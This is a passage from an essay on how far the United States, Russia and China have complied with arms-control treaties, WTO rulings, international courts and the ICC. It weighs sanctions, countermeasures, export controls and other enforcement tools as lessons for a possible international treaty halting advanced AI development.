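The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and, unlike the NPT, lets no country keep the weapons it covers. Every party must declare its stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. In July 2023, the OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304 tonnes had been destroyed. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of this and the United States about 28,000.

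Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent. Both had missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012, and the other parties let them continue under new schedules. The last American schedule ran to 30 September 2023, according to Israel National News.

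Neither government was giving up much military strength. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, and VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the weapons obsolete. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The convention required them to destroy the rest and brought in outside inspectors. Disposal still cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

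The convention has done less about weapons that a government might be hiding. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception. A refusal would therefore break international law, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its own law to excuse breaking a treaty.

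In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but Britain did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. An inspection might have found nothing, because a state can keep inspectors off a site for up to 108 hours after they land.

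The great powers have also fought over who runs the OPCW. In 2002 the United States tried to remove its first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil, whom the members had unanimously re-elected two years earlier. American officials accused him of mismanagement, but Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while Washington was preparing for war. The United States paid over a fifth of the budget and threatened to stop paying. In April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year, but a successor had already replaced him.

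The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 41 seats, none of them permanent. In November 2023 the members gave the three seats open to Eastern Europe to Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine, leaving Russia off the Council for the first time. No such vote has removed a nuclear-weapon state from the Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Russia kept its other rights as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and losing the seat did not give inspectors access to any Russian laboratory.

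### Missiles, warheads and nuclear tests

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a harder test because it covered modern missiles that both sides had recently deployed. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile factories.

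The INF Treaty is the best evidence in this record that a great power will open military sites to a rival when both gain from it. Moscow had refused such inspections in 1946 and 1961. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, and the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could have hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The two governments argued over secret intelligence for more than four years, without inspectors who could have helped settle the question. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

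New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, came into force in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine.

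Russia said it would still observe the caps. Its foreign ministry later said that it had done so until the treaty expired and that the United States had made a similar commitment, BusinessDay reported. An American assessment quoted in FAS's *The Aftermath* found that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. If both statements are roughly right, the two countries stayed at or near the limits for three years without inspections. Each could have loaded more warheads onto existing missiles fairly quickly, so neither had much to gain by exceeding the limits first.

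In September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's caps for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The American government wanted a new agreement that also covered Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join disarmament talks at this stage because the two largest arsenals had to shrink first. Russia promised to respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. In November Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

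The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a working monitoring system even though the treaty has never come into force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to match the American position. The treaty's organisation has built about nine tenths of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories, which monitor for explosions and test the air for radioactive traces. The network detected all six North Korean tests. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force.

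No great power openly tested a nuclear weapon between China's last test in July 1996 and the end of 2025. The United States gave up little by not testing, because it had data from more than 1,000 tests and could use computers to check its warheads. Each government also knew that a test would free the others to resume testing. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

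### Steel tariffs and the Appellate Body

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30 per cent on most imported steel. The European Union and seven countries complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose Appellate Body ruled against the United States in November 2003. The EU had prepared tariffs on American goods worth about $2.2 billion a year, including Florida citrus fruit and textiles from the Carolinas, states whose voters mattered to Bush's party. WTO rules would let the EU impose these tariffs once the members had adopted the ruling. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, six days before the members adopted it.

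He said the tariffs had already achieved their purpose. American carmakers and other steel buyers had also been pressing him to drop them, so the EU's threat was not the only reason, but it best explains the timing.

The threat of retaliation has also led Congress to change the law. In December 2015 it repealed a rule requiring shops to label beef and pork by country of origin, eleven days after WTO arbitrators capped Canadian and Mexican retaliation at about $1 billion of American trade a year.

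Congress can ignore a WTO ruling for decades when the penalty is small. In 2000 a WTO panel found that American law wrongly let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. Arbitrators put the EU's loss at about €1.2 million a year. The administration was still conferring with Congress about that case, and about part of a 2001 ruling on Japanese steel, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). In a dispute over South Korean washing machines, by contrast, the Commerce Department revoked the duties itself in 2019.

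The American government does not always comply with trade rulings, even when it can act without Congress. One dispute with China concerns how the Commerce Department calculates duties, much of which the department could change by itself. Arbitrators decided in 2019 that China could seek to retaliate on about $3.6 billion of trade a year, but in April 2026 the United States still reported only that it would consult interested parties.

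China's record is a similar mix of compliance and evasion. After losing a case over its limits on exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics, it scrapped the quotas at the start of 2015. It later controlled exports in other ways, and in 2025, during a trade dispute with Washington, it required licences to export several of these metals.

The United States has since disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, the tribunal that ruled against Bush. The body needs three members to hear a case, and the WTO appoints them by consensus, so a single government can prevent an appointment. The Trump administration began blocking every candidate in 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left. President Biden did not reverse the policy (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 WTO members to fill the vacancies,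 for the 98th time by one count (Kanth 2026, *Trade*).

A government that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to a tribunal with no members, so the ruling never takes effect. Most losing governments have done this, according to Lester's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. In February 2026 the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments to the tribunal for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *WTO*).

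The United States complains that the World Trade Organization's appeals tribunal invented obligations. The Office of the US Trade Representative argues that the limits on the tribunal's powers protect American sovereignty by keeping the country from being subject to rules that Congress has not approved. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism, but few wanted to stop all appeals. China, the EU and others have set up a substitute appeal process, which binds only those who join.

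In 2018 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imported steel, citing national security. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in December 2022, but the Biden administration said it would keep the tariff and appealed to the WTO's appeals tribunal, which had no judges to hear the case.

### Judgments against Washington, Beijing and Moscow

If a country doesn't comply with a trade ruling, the winner can retaliate with tariffs. Most international courts can't authorize this kind of retaliation, and their record against great powers is worse.

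In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The United States had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed, it tried to exclude disputes involving Central America, but the Court held that this came too late. The United States then stopped taking part in the case and withdrew its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the Court ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully, told it to stop and ordered it to pay compensation. That October the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for full compliance, which eleven members had supported. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after an election brought in a government friendlier to the United States, and never received compensation.

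The United States failed to comply with a later ruling even though the president wanted to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ordered the country to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President Bush instructed state courts to obey. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the judgment was not enforceable law inside the United States and that the president could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August. If an AI treaty relied on American judges to carry out an international order, Congress would need to pass a law requiring them to do so.

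China has refused to obey an arbitration award made under a treaty it had ratified. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows one party to take certain disputes to arbitration without the other's agreement, and the Philippines brought a case against China in 2013. China refused to take part, arguing that the dispute was about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the arbitrators had no power to decide. On 12 July 2016 they ruled unanimously that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis, and that it had violated Philippine rights by building on Mischief Reef and interfering with fishing. China called the award null and void and kept its base on the reef. Its coastguard has since used water cannon against Philippine ships.

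Russia boycotted a smaller case under the same convention but still did part of what was demanded. It had seized a Greenpeace ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, during a protest in 2013, and an international tribunal ordered it to free the ship and crew. Russia released the crew under its own amnesty and the ship some months later. In 2019 it paid €2.7 million to settle the claim. The sum was small for a state with Russia's budget, and Russia never had to admit that the tribunal had authority.

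### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. The United States, Russia and China are not among its 125 members, as the German broadcaster DW notes. But the ICC can charge citizens of non-member countries with most of these crimes if they commit them on a member's territory. It therefore claims authority over citizens of great powers that never agreed to it, which very few international bodies do.

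ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2023) announced an arrest warrant for President Putin on 17 March 2023, over the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. The ICC has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. Putin skipped a summit that August in South Africa, a court member that would have been legally required to arrest him. Mongolia, another member, welcomed him a year later. Tajikistan has twice failed to arrest him, and on 20 November 2026 it gave notice that it would leave the court, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). The warrant has restricted Putin's travel slightly but has not stopped the war.

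Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, went on trial in The Hague on 30 November 2026 over killings in his campaign against drugs. Philippine police had arrested him in 2025 and handed him over. The same could happen to Putin only if he lost power or travelled to a country willing to arrest him.

The United States has gone further than Russia, which refuses to cooperate with the ICC, and is trying to shut the court down. It objects to the court's warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and to an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan, which the court's prosecutors have since given low priority. Trump sanctioned court officials in his first term, Biden lifted the sanctions and Trump brought them back in 2025, as Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026) recounts. By August 2026 they covered nine of the 18 judges and both deputy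 prosecutors, according to Associated Press' *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court’s president* (2026), and one judge had lost the use of her credit cards.

In July Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced a campaign to dismantle the International Criminal Court (ICC). Only the court's members can dissolve it, as JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out. On 9 October the United States sanctioned the whole institution. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," Rubio said, according to Outlook India's *US Imposes Sanctions On ICC* (2026).

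US sanctions affect the International Criminal Court (ICC) mainly through companies. Banks outside the United States may stop serving the court for fear of losing access to the American financial system, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026). Libnanews' *CPI* (2026) reports that a temporary licence lets members pay their contributions and the court pay its staff and rent until 7 April 2027. To prepare for that date, the court has replaced Microsoft software and paid some salaries in advance, and diplomats have discussed moving its accounts to the European Central Bank, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026).

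Washington wants the International Criminal Court to try only citizens of its member countries. When the members met in The Hague on 30 November, diplomats expected no agreement on reforms, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). They thought blanket immunity for citizens of non-member countries unlikely, but several said in private that the members could clarify the court's power over those countries' sitting leaders. The meeting was still under pressure from the American demand on 4 December, as Hürriyet's *Trump’tan UCM’ye yetki baskısı* reported. Any amendment to the court's statute would need a two-thirds vote followed by ratification, and Infokava puts the earliest possible vote at December 2027.

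Seven countries decided to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the year to November 2026. Human Rights Watch cautions that not all of them did so because of American pressure. Russia is also lobbying states to leave, diplomats told reporters. The American, Chinese and Russian governments cannot agree to discuss warhead numbers, but in their November declaration Trump, Xi and Putin did agree that the ICC and similar institutions "must not abuse their jurisdiction", as quoted in ABP Live's *‘Nuclear War Must Never Be Fought’*.

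In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, the legal scholar Pearce suggests the ICC as a model for enforcing a halt to advanced AI, because a treaty would have to control companies and researchers and the ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces rules against private persons. He would copy its detailed duties of cooperation and its principle of complementarity, under which the court acts only when national courts fail to. He thinks governments are unlikely to put AI development under an international criminal court, and the events of 2026 support him on that. Personal liability might still deter a researcher who hopes to travel or work abroad, but a developer whose own government wanted the system built could avoid arrest by staying at home.

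### Comparing the explanations

| Case | What the rule required | What the great power did | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpiles | Destroy all declared weapons under inspection | The United States and Russia did so, years late | Little military value; reciprocity |
| INF Treaty | Destroy a class of missiles and admit inspectors | Both complied at first; the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating | Reciprocity, then its breakdown |
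| New START | Cap warheads and allow inspections | Russia ended inspections; both stayed at or near the caps until 2026 | Reciprocity |
| Test ban | No nuclear explosions, once in force | No open tests from August 1996 to the end of 2025 | Low cost; reciprocity |
| Steel tariffs of 2002 | Lift them | The United States lifted them | Retaliation; pressure from steel buyers |
| Music royalties | Change the law | The United States has not done so since 2000 | Tiny penalty; Congress would have to act |
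| Steel tariffs of 2018 | Lift them | The United States kept them and appealed to an empty tribunal | The ruling never took effect |
| Nicaragua | Stop aiding rebels and pay compensation | The United States vetoed a resolution and paid nothing | High stakes; no penalty |
| Mexican prisoners | Review 51 convictions | Bush tried to comply; Texas refused | Domestic law |
| South China Sea | Respect Philippine fishing and seabed rights | China rejected the award | High stakes; no penalty |
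| ICC | Members must arrest Putin | Russia rejects the charges; the United States sanctions the court | Neither power joined; both can punish those who cooperate |

Reciprocity explains the arms-control cases best. It even accounts for the three years in which American and Russian forces stayed close to New START's limits without inspections. But it works only when the two sides are similarly strong and each can respond to a violation before it is too late. It also fails when a third country grows strong outside the agreement, as China did.

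Governments that gave way in trade disputes did so because of retaliation, but the amount authorised is a poor guide to the result. Bush backed down when faced with $2.2 billion in EU retaliation, while his successors have not done so over China's $3.6 billion. The political value of the targets and the ease of changing the policy probably mattered more than the sum.

In these cases, domestic law explains more failures than successes. It gave the US president a right to refuse chemical inspectors, and it prevented Bush from carrying out the ruling on the Mexican prisoners. A treaty could try to make domestic law support compliance instead, by requiring each party to pass laws that its own courts enforce against AI companies. None of these cases shows whether such laws would hold against a determined president.

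Realists would say that great powers give up weapons when they lose little by doing so. This explains the chemical weapons case well, since American planners had written off most of their stockpile before the treaty existed, but it explains the INF case poorly because the American and Soviet armies had both valued their missiles.

The whole record also suffers from selection bias. If a great power considers ten treaties and signs only the six it would have obeyed anyway, its compliance will be perfect, but the treaties will have changed nothing. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that states mostly comply because most treaties require little more than states would have done without them. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, so it does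 not count against their compliance record.

Famous court cases make great powers look less compliant than they usually are. Governments usually settle the disputes they are willing to lose, so the disputes that end in a defiant veto are the ones a great power cared about most. The South China Sea award is therefore a poor guide to ordinary compliance, just as the chemical stockpiles are a poor guide to hard cases.

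The most informative cases are those in which a power wanted to break a rule it had accepted. The United States left the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice after Nicaragua sued it. Russia stopped New START inspections when relations collapsed over Ukraine. The clearest exception is President George W. Bush's steel tariffs, which he lifted within a month of losing at a WTO tribunal that the United States had helped to create. Sixteen years later, that tribunal could no longer hear cases because its vacancies had not been filled. The WTO's founders could have prevented this by letting a majority of members fill them, if the United States had been willing to join on those terms.

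## What can be done to a great power that breaks the rules or leaves

President Bush lifted his steel tariffs partly because the European Union was about to retaliate, which the United States could not veto. Other states could also impose most penalties on a great power without facing a veto, either under their own laws or by voting in a body where no state has one. They usually hold back because the penalties would hurt them too. The table lists the responses from mildest to most severe.

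| Response | Who may decide | Can a veto stop it? | Main cost to the punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Any government, inspectorate or scientist | No | They may have to reveal how they know |
| Loss of votes or seats | The other members of the body concerned | Usually not, but suspension from the UN needs the Security Council | Less contact with the violator; perhaps lost contributions |
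| Countermeasures | Any state that the breach injures | No | Retaliation; the collapse of other agreements |
| Trade and technology denial | Each exporting country | Only if they want the Council to make it compulsory | Lost sales; counter-embargoes |
| Financial sanctions | Countries whose banks and currencies the violator uses | Only if they want the Council to make it compulsory | Dearer imports; less trust in their currencies |
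| Force | The Council, or a state claiming self-defence | Yes in the Council; no for self-defence | Possibly a nuclear war |

### Publicity and votes

Publicity has worked on China at least once. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, had ended nearly all legal production of the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell back, without an international inspection or a threat of sanctions.

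The factories were breaking Chinese law to make cheap insulating foam, so Beijing lost little by stopping them. Publicity would probably do less to stop a secret AI project that the government itself had ordered.

A body can also take away a violator's vote or seat. In April 2022, the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council for invading Ukraine, by 93 votes to 24 with 58 abstentions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had already expelled Russia in March. As a result, Russians cannot take their government to the European Court of Human Rights over anything it did after 16 September 2022, so the expulsion hurt them more than it hurt the government. An AI agency that expelled the United States or China would lose its right to inspect that country. It would do better to suspend the country's vote and keep the country's duties in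 force.

### Uniting for Peace

The General Assembly gave itself a way round the veto in November 1950, during the Korean War. Under its Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly can take up a threat to the peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting. It can then recommend joint measures, including armed force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council can call an emergency session of the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto this because the vote is procedural.

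In May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended that states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China, whose troops were fighting UN forces in Korea. The Soviet Union kept supplying China, and the war lasted two more years.

In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and vetoed action in the UN Security Council. The General Assembly called for a ceasefire, and both countries had withdrawn by the end of the year. But the pressure that mattered most came from the United States. Investors were selling the pound, and the United States would not support an International Monetary Fund loan until Britain agreed to leave. Suez is a rare case of outsiders making permanent members reverse a military operation, but Britain depended on a stronger ally, and neither the United States nor China does today.

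The Council voted 11 to 1 on 27 February 2022 to call the Assembly into emergency session over Ukraine. Russia, which had vetoed a resolution on its invasion two days earlier, could not block this one. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. It later rejected Russia's annexations and recommended a register of war damage, but it did not recommend sanctions or force. Even the condemnations depended on who led the coalition. In February 2025 the United States voted against a resolution backed by Ukraine and its European allies, which passed with only 93 votes.

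The Assembly could condemn a forbidden American or Chinese training run in the same way. Its vote would not bind anyone, but it would help governments justify sanctions at home.

### Countermeasures

If one state breaks a legal duty to another, the injured state may answer with an act that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own obligations under a trade agreement. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must normally first call on the violator to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate to the injury, must be reversible as far as possible, and must not involve force.

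No court or council has to approve a countermeasure in advance. In 1978, for example, arbitrators accepted that the United States could respond to French restrictions on an American airline by stopping some French flights to Los Angeles. But a state whose countermeasure is later found unjustified has itself broken the law.

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a treaty breach injures every other party if it radically changes the position of them all. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would probably meet this test, so Brazil could respond to an American violation as lawfully as China could. The law is less settled on whether states outside the treaty could take countermeasures to defend a common interest.

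A great power that leaves after giving proper notice has broken no rule, so its departure would not justify countermeasures. Other states could still do anything already lawful, such as expelling its diplomats or refusing to sell it chips. Drafters who want departure to have further consequences have to write them into the treaty, as the MIRI agreement does by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters.

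### What sanctions did to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others imposed the heaviest sanctions on a major economy in decades. They didn't need a UN vote, but the EU needed the consent of all its members, and Hungary repeatedly used this requirement to delay or weaken measures. The coalition froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. It also cut large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments, and banned sales of advanced chips and much industrial machinery to Russia.

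In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russia's economy to shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by little more than 1 per cent, then grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years as the government spent heavily on the war. High oil and gas prices helped, and China and India bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying. Russia's trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023. Western chips kept reaching Russian weapons factories through intermediaries in other countries, though at higher prices.

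The strain on Russia's economy showed later. By October 2024 the central bank had raised its interest rate to 21 per cent to contain inflation, and growth slowed to about 1 per cent in 2025.

Punishing Russia was also expensive for the countries that did it, partly because Russia cut its gas deliveries in response. In August 2022 European gas prices reached more than ten times their usual level, and governments spent hundreds of billions of euros protecting households and companies.

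The sanctions made the war more expensive for Russia, but they had not made it withdraw by the end of 2025. Western governments had warned of severe sanctions for months before the invasion, and the threat did not deter Russia. Putin may have expected milder sanctions, and the freeze on Russia's reserves surprised many people. A treaty that fixed its penalties in advance would reduce that kind of misjudgment.

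A similar campaign against China would be much harder, because China's economy was about ten times as large as Russia's before the war and China makes far more of what other countries buy. Even Iran, whose economy is far smaller than either, kept its nuclear programme through years of sanctions. Financial sanctions against the United States are even harder to imagine. Banks around the world need access to dollars, so most would obey Washington over a coalition trying to punish it.

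### Chips and minerals

The United States and China can each deny the other something it needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 per cent of the world's mined antimony in 2025, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use such minerals in semiconductors, satellites and weapons.

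China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, after President Biden widened the chip controls. It put controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, when Trump raised tariffs, and extended them in October, as VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) recounts. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea, and China suspended the ban and the October controls for a year. The Straits Times reported that the mineral controls had helped push Washington to back down. China thus changed US policy through economic pressure, within months and without a vote anywhere, but the policy concerned tariffs and China had a near-monopoly on the minerals.

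The contest resumed in November 2026, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting remote access to advanced American chips in other countries. The rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That amount equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which could pass the MIRI agreement's ceiling on training in a little over two weeks. The rule also requires licences for many sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

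A national rule of this kind can immediately affect companies in other countries. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that the new restrictions led South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers to suspend some shipments to China. But the rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate them. According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which the law firm takes as a sign of a split within the government.

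Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's commerce and foreign ministries objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Even so, on 24 November China extended the pause in its minerals ban until 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China's ban on exports to American military users stayed in force. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* had advised China not to reimpose its rare-earth controls because that would end the truce. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. The truce expires on 10 January.

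The United States and China can each hurt the other badly, and fear of retaliation keeps both from using all their leverage. Neither has got the other to agree to slow its AI programme. American chip controls apply to China whatever it does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to change what it does. They would help enforce a treaty if Washington offered to lift some of them while China complied and to restore them if it cheated.

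Using this leverage also weakens it, because its targets look for alternatives. The United States has urged other economies to find new sources of minerals, and Huawei is trying to match Nvidia's chips. If the United States broke a treaty, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle cut off its supply of chips, memory and chipmaking machines. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally.

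### Force

American officials considered bombing China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964. They sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action without success, and in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb a month later. The United States would not take that risk even when China had no nuclear weapons. Now that China has them, a threat to bomb its data centres would be believable only if American leaders thought the alternative was even worse. The covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would be less dangerous, though the target could still retaliate.

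### Do treaties need penalties?

Some legal scholars think penalties matter much less than this ladder implies. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. Officials have little time to reconsider whether each rule is worth following, so they follow it by default, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade them. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and sometimes change their view of those interests during the negotiations. Chayes and Chayes call sanctions "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy".

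Chayes and Chayes argue that most treaty violations come from unclear wording, a government's inability to do what it promised, or social and economic changes beyond its control. Their remedies are openness, technical and financial help, and better ways to settle disputes. China's handling of CFC-11 fits this view well. They admit that nobody can prove either their starting assumption or the realist one, that states break treaties whenever it suits them.

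They would also judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is "acceptable", without requiring strict compliance from everyone. That standard is reasonable for tariffs, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive one serious violation. They also note that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but whale numbers collapsed because the quotas were too high. Every country could likewise respect a limit on AI training that turned out to be too high.

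In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom attribute good compliance to undemanding treaties. They compare the Chayes view to that of a school board member who finds no more mistakes at school concerts after the schools cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestras have switched to easier pieces. To account for how demanding a treaty is, they measure its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

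One argument is that deeper treaties need heavier punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In the model behind this argument, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each punishes cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. Two periods of suspension are enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent suspension can support a cut of only about 37 per cent. To deter cheating, the violator's loss from the penalty must be at least as large as its gain from cheating, regardless of the harm to others. This is discouraging for an AI treaty, since a violator might hope to gain lasting dominance over its rivals.

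Downs and colleagues also describe great powers deliberately cheating on the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed nearly 36,000 tons, 3,000 over the limit, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth. American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding to those they knew of or suspected. Better inspection would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

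The INF Treaty is the main difficulty for Downs and colleagues' argument, because it required deep cuts but set no formal penalties. They suspect that it was shallower than it looks, since the Soviet government was changing so much that it might have cut its missiles anyway. That may be right, but if a treaty counts as shallow whenever a government's goals have changed, the theory becomes hard to disprove.

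They also pointed to the WTO, where governments agreed to freer trade and stronger enforcement together, although the United States has since disabled the WTO's Appellate Body.

### Making it expensive to stay outside

In a 1994 article, the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that have to survive without an outside enforcer. A treaty like this is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such a treaty can keep many members only when it achieves little more than they would have done separately. When cooperation would achieve a lot, each country is tempted to stay out and benefit from the others' efforts.

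This result is less discouraging for AI than for the environment, because a treaty on superintelligence depends mainly on two members, and if one left, it could not count on the other to stay. But each is tempted to try to win the race, and Barrett's model does not cover that temptation.

At that time Barrett doubted that the Montreal Protocol had achieved much, and Downs and colleagues quoted him in support of their case. His 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft* gave the protocol more credit, largely because of its trade limits. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling CFCs to those countries or buying products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. Each country that joined shrank the market open to those that had not. The threat was believable because members lost little by imposing the limits, which kept out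 competitors still using the banned gases. Every UN member has now joined.

An AI treaty could similarly ban members from selling chips or cloud computing to countries outside it. But we can learn little from the Montreal Protocol about how such a ban would work on a great power, because its members never had to coerce one. Making CFCs gave no country a chance to dominate the world. The United States had pushed for the treaty, and American companies were developing substitutes. China joined in 1991, after the richer members had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

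Hathaway and Shapiro argue in *Outcasting* (2011) that outcasting of this kind is a real form of law enforcement, so international law can be law even though it has no police. They find examples as far back as medieval Iceland. Their modern examples, listed in an Opinio Juris blog post about the article (*Outcasting*, 2011), include the Montreal Protocol, countermeasures, Security Council sanctions and the Universal Postal Union.

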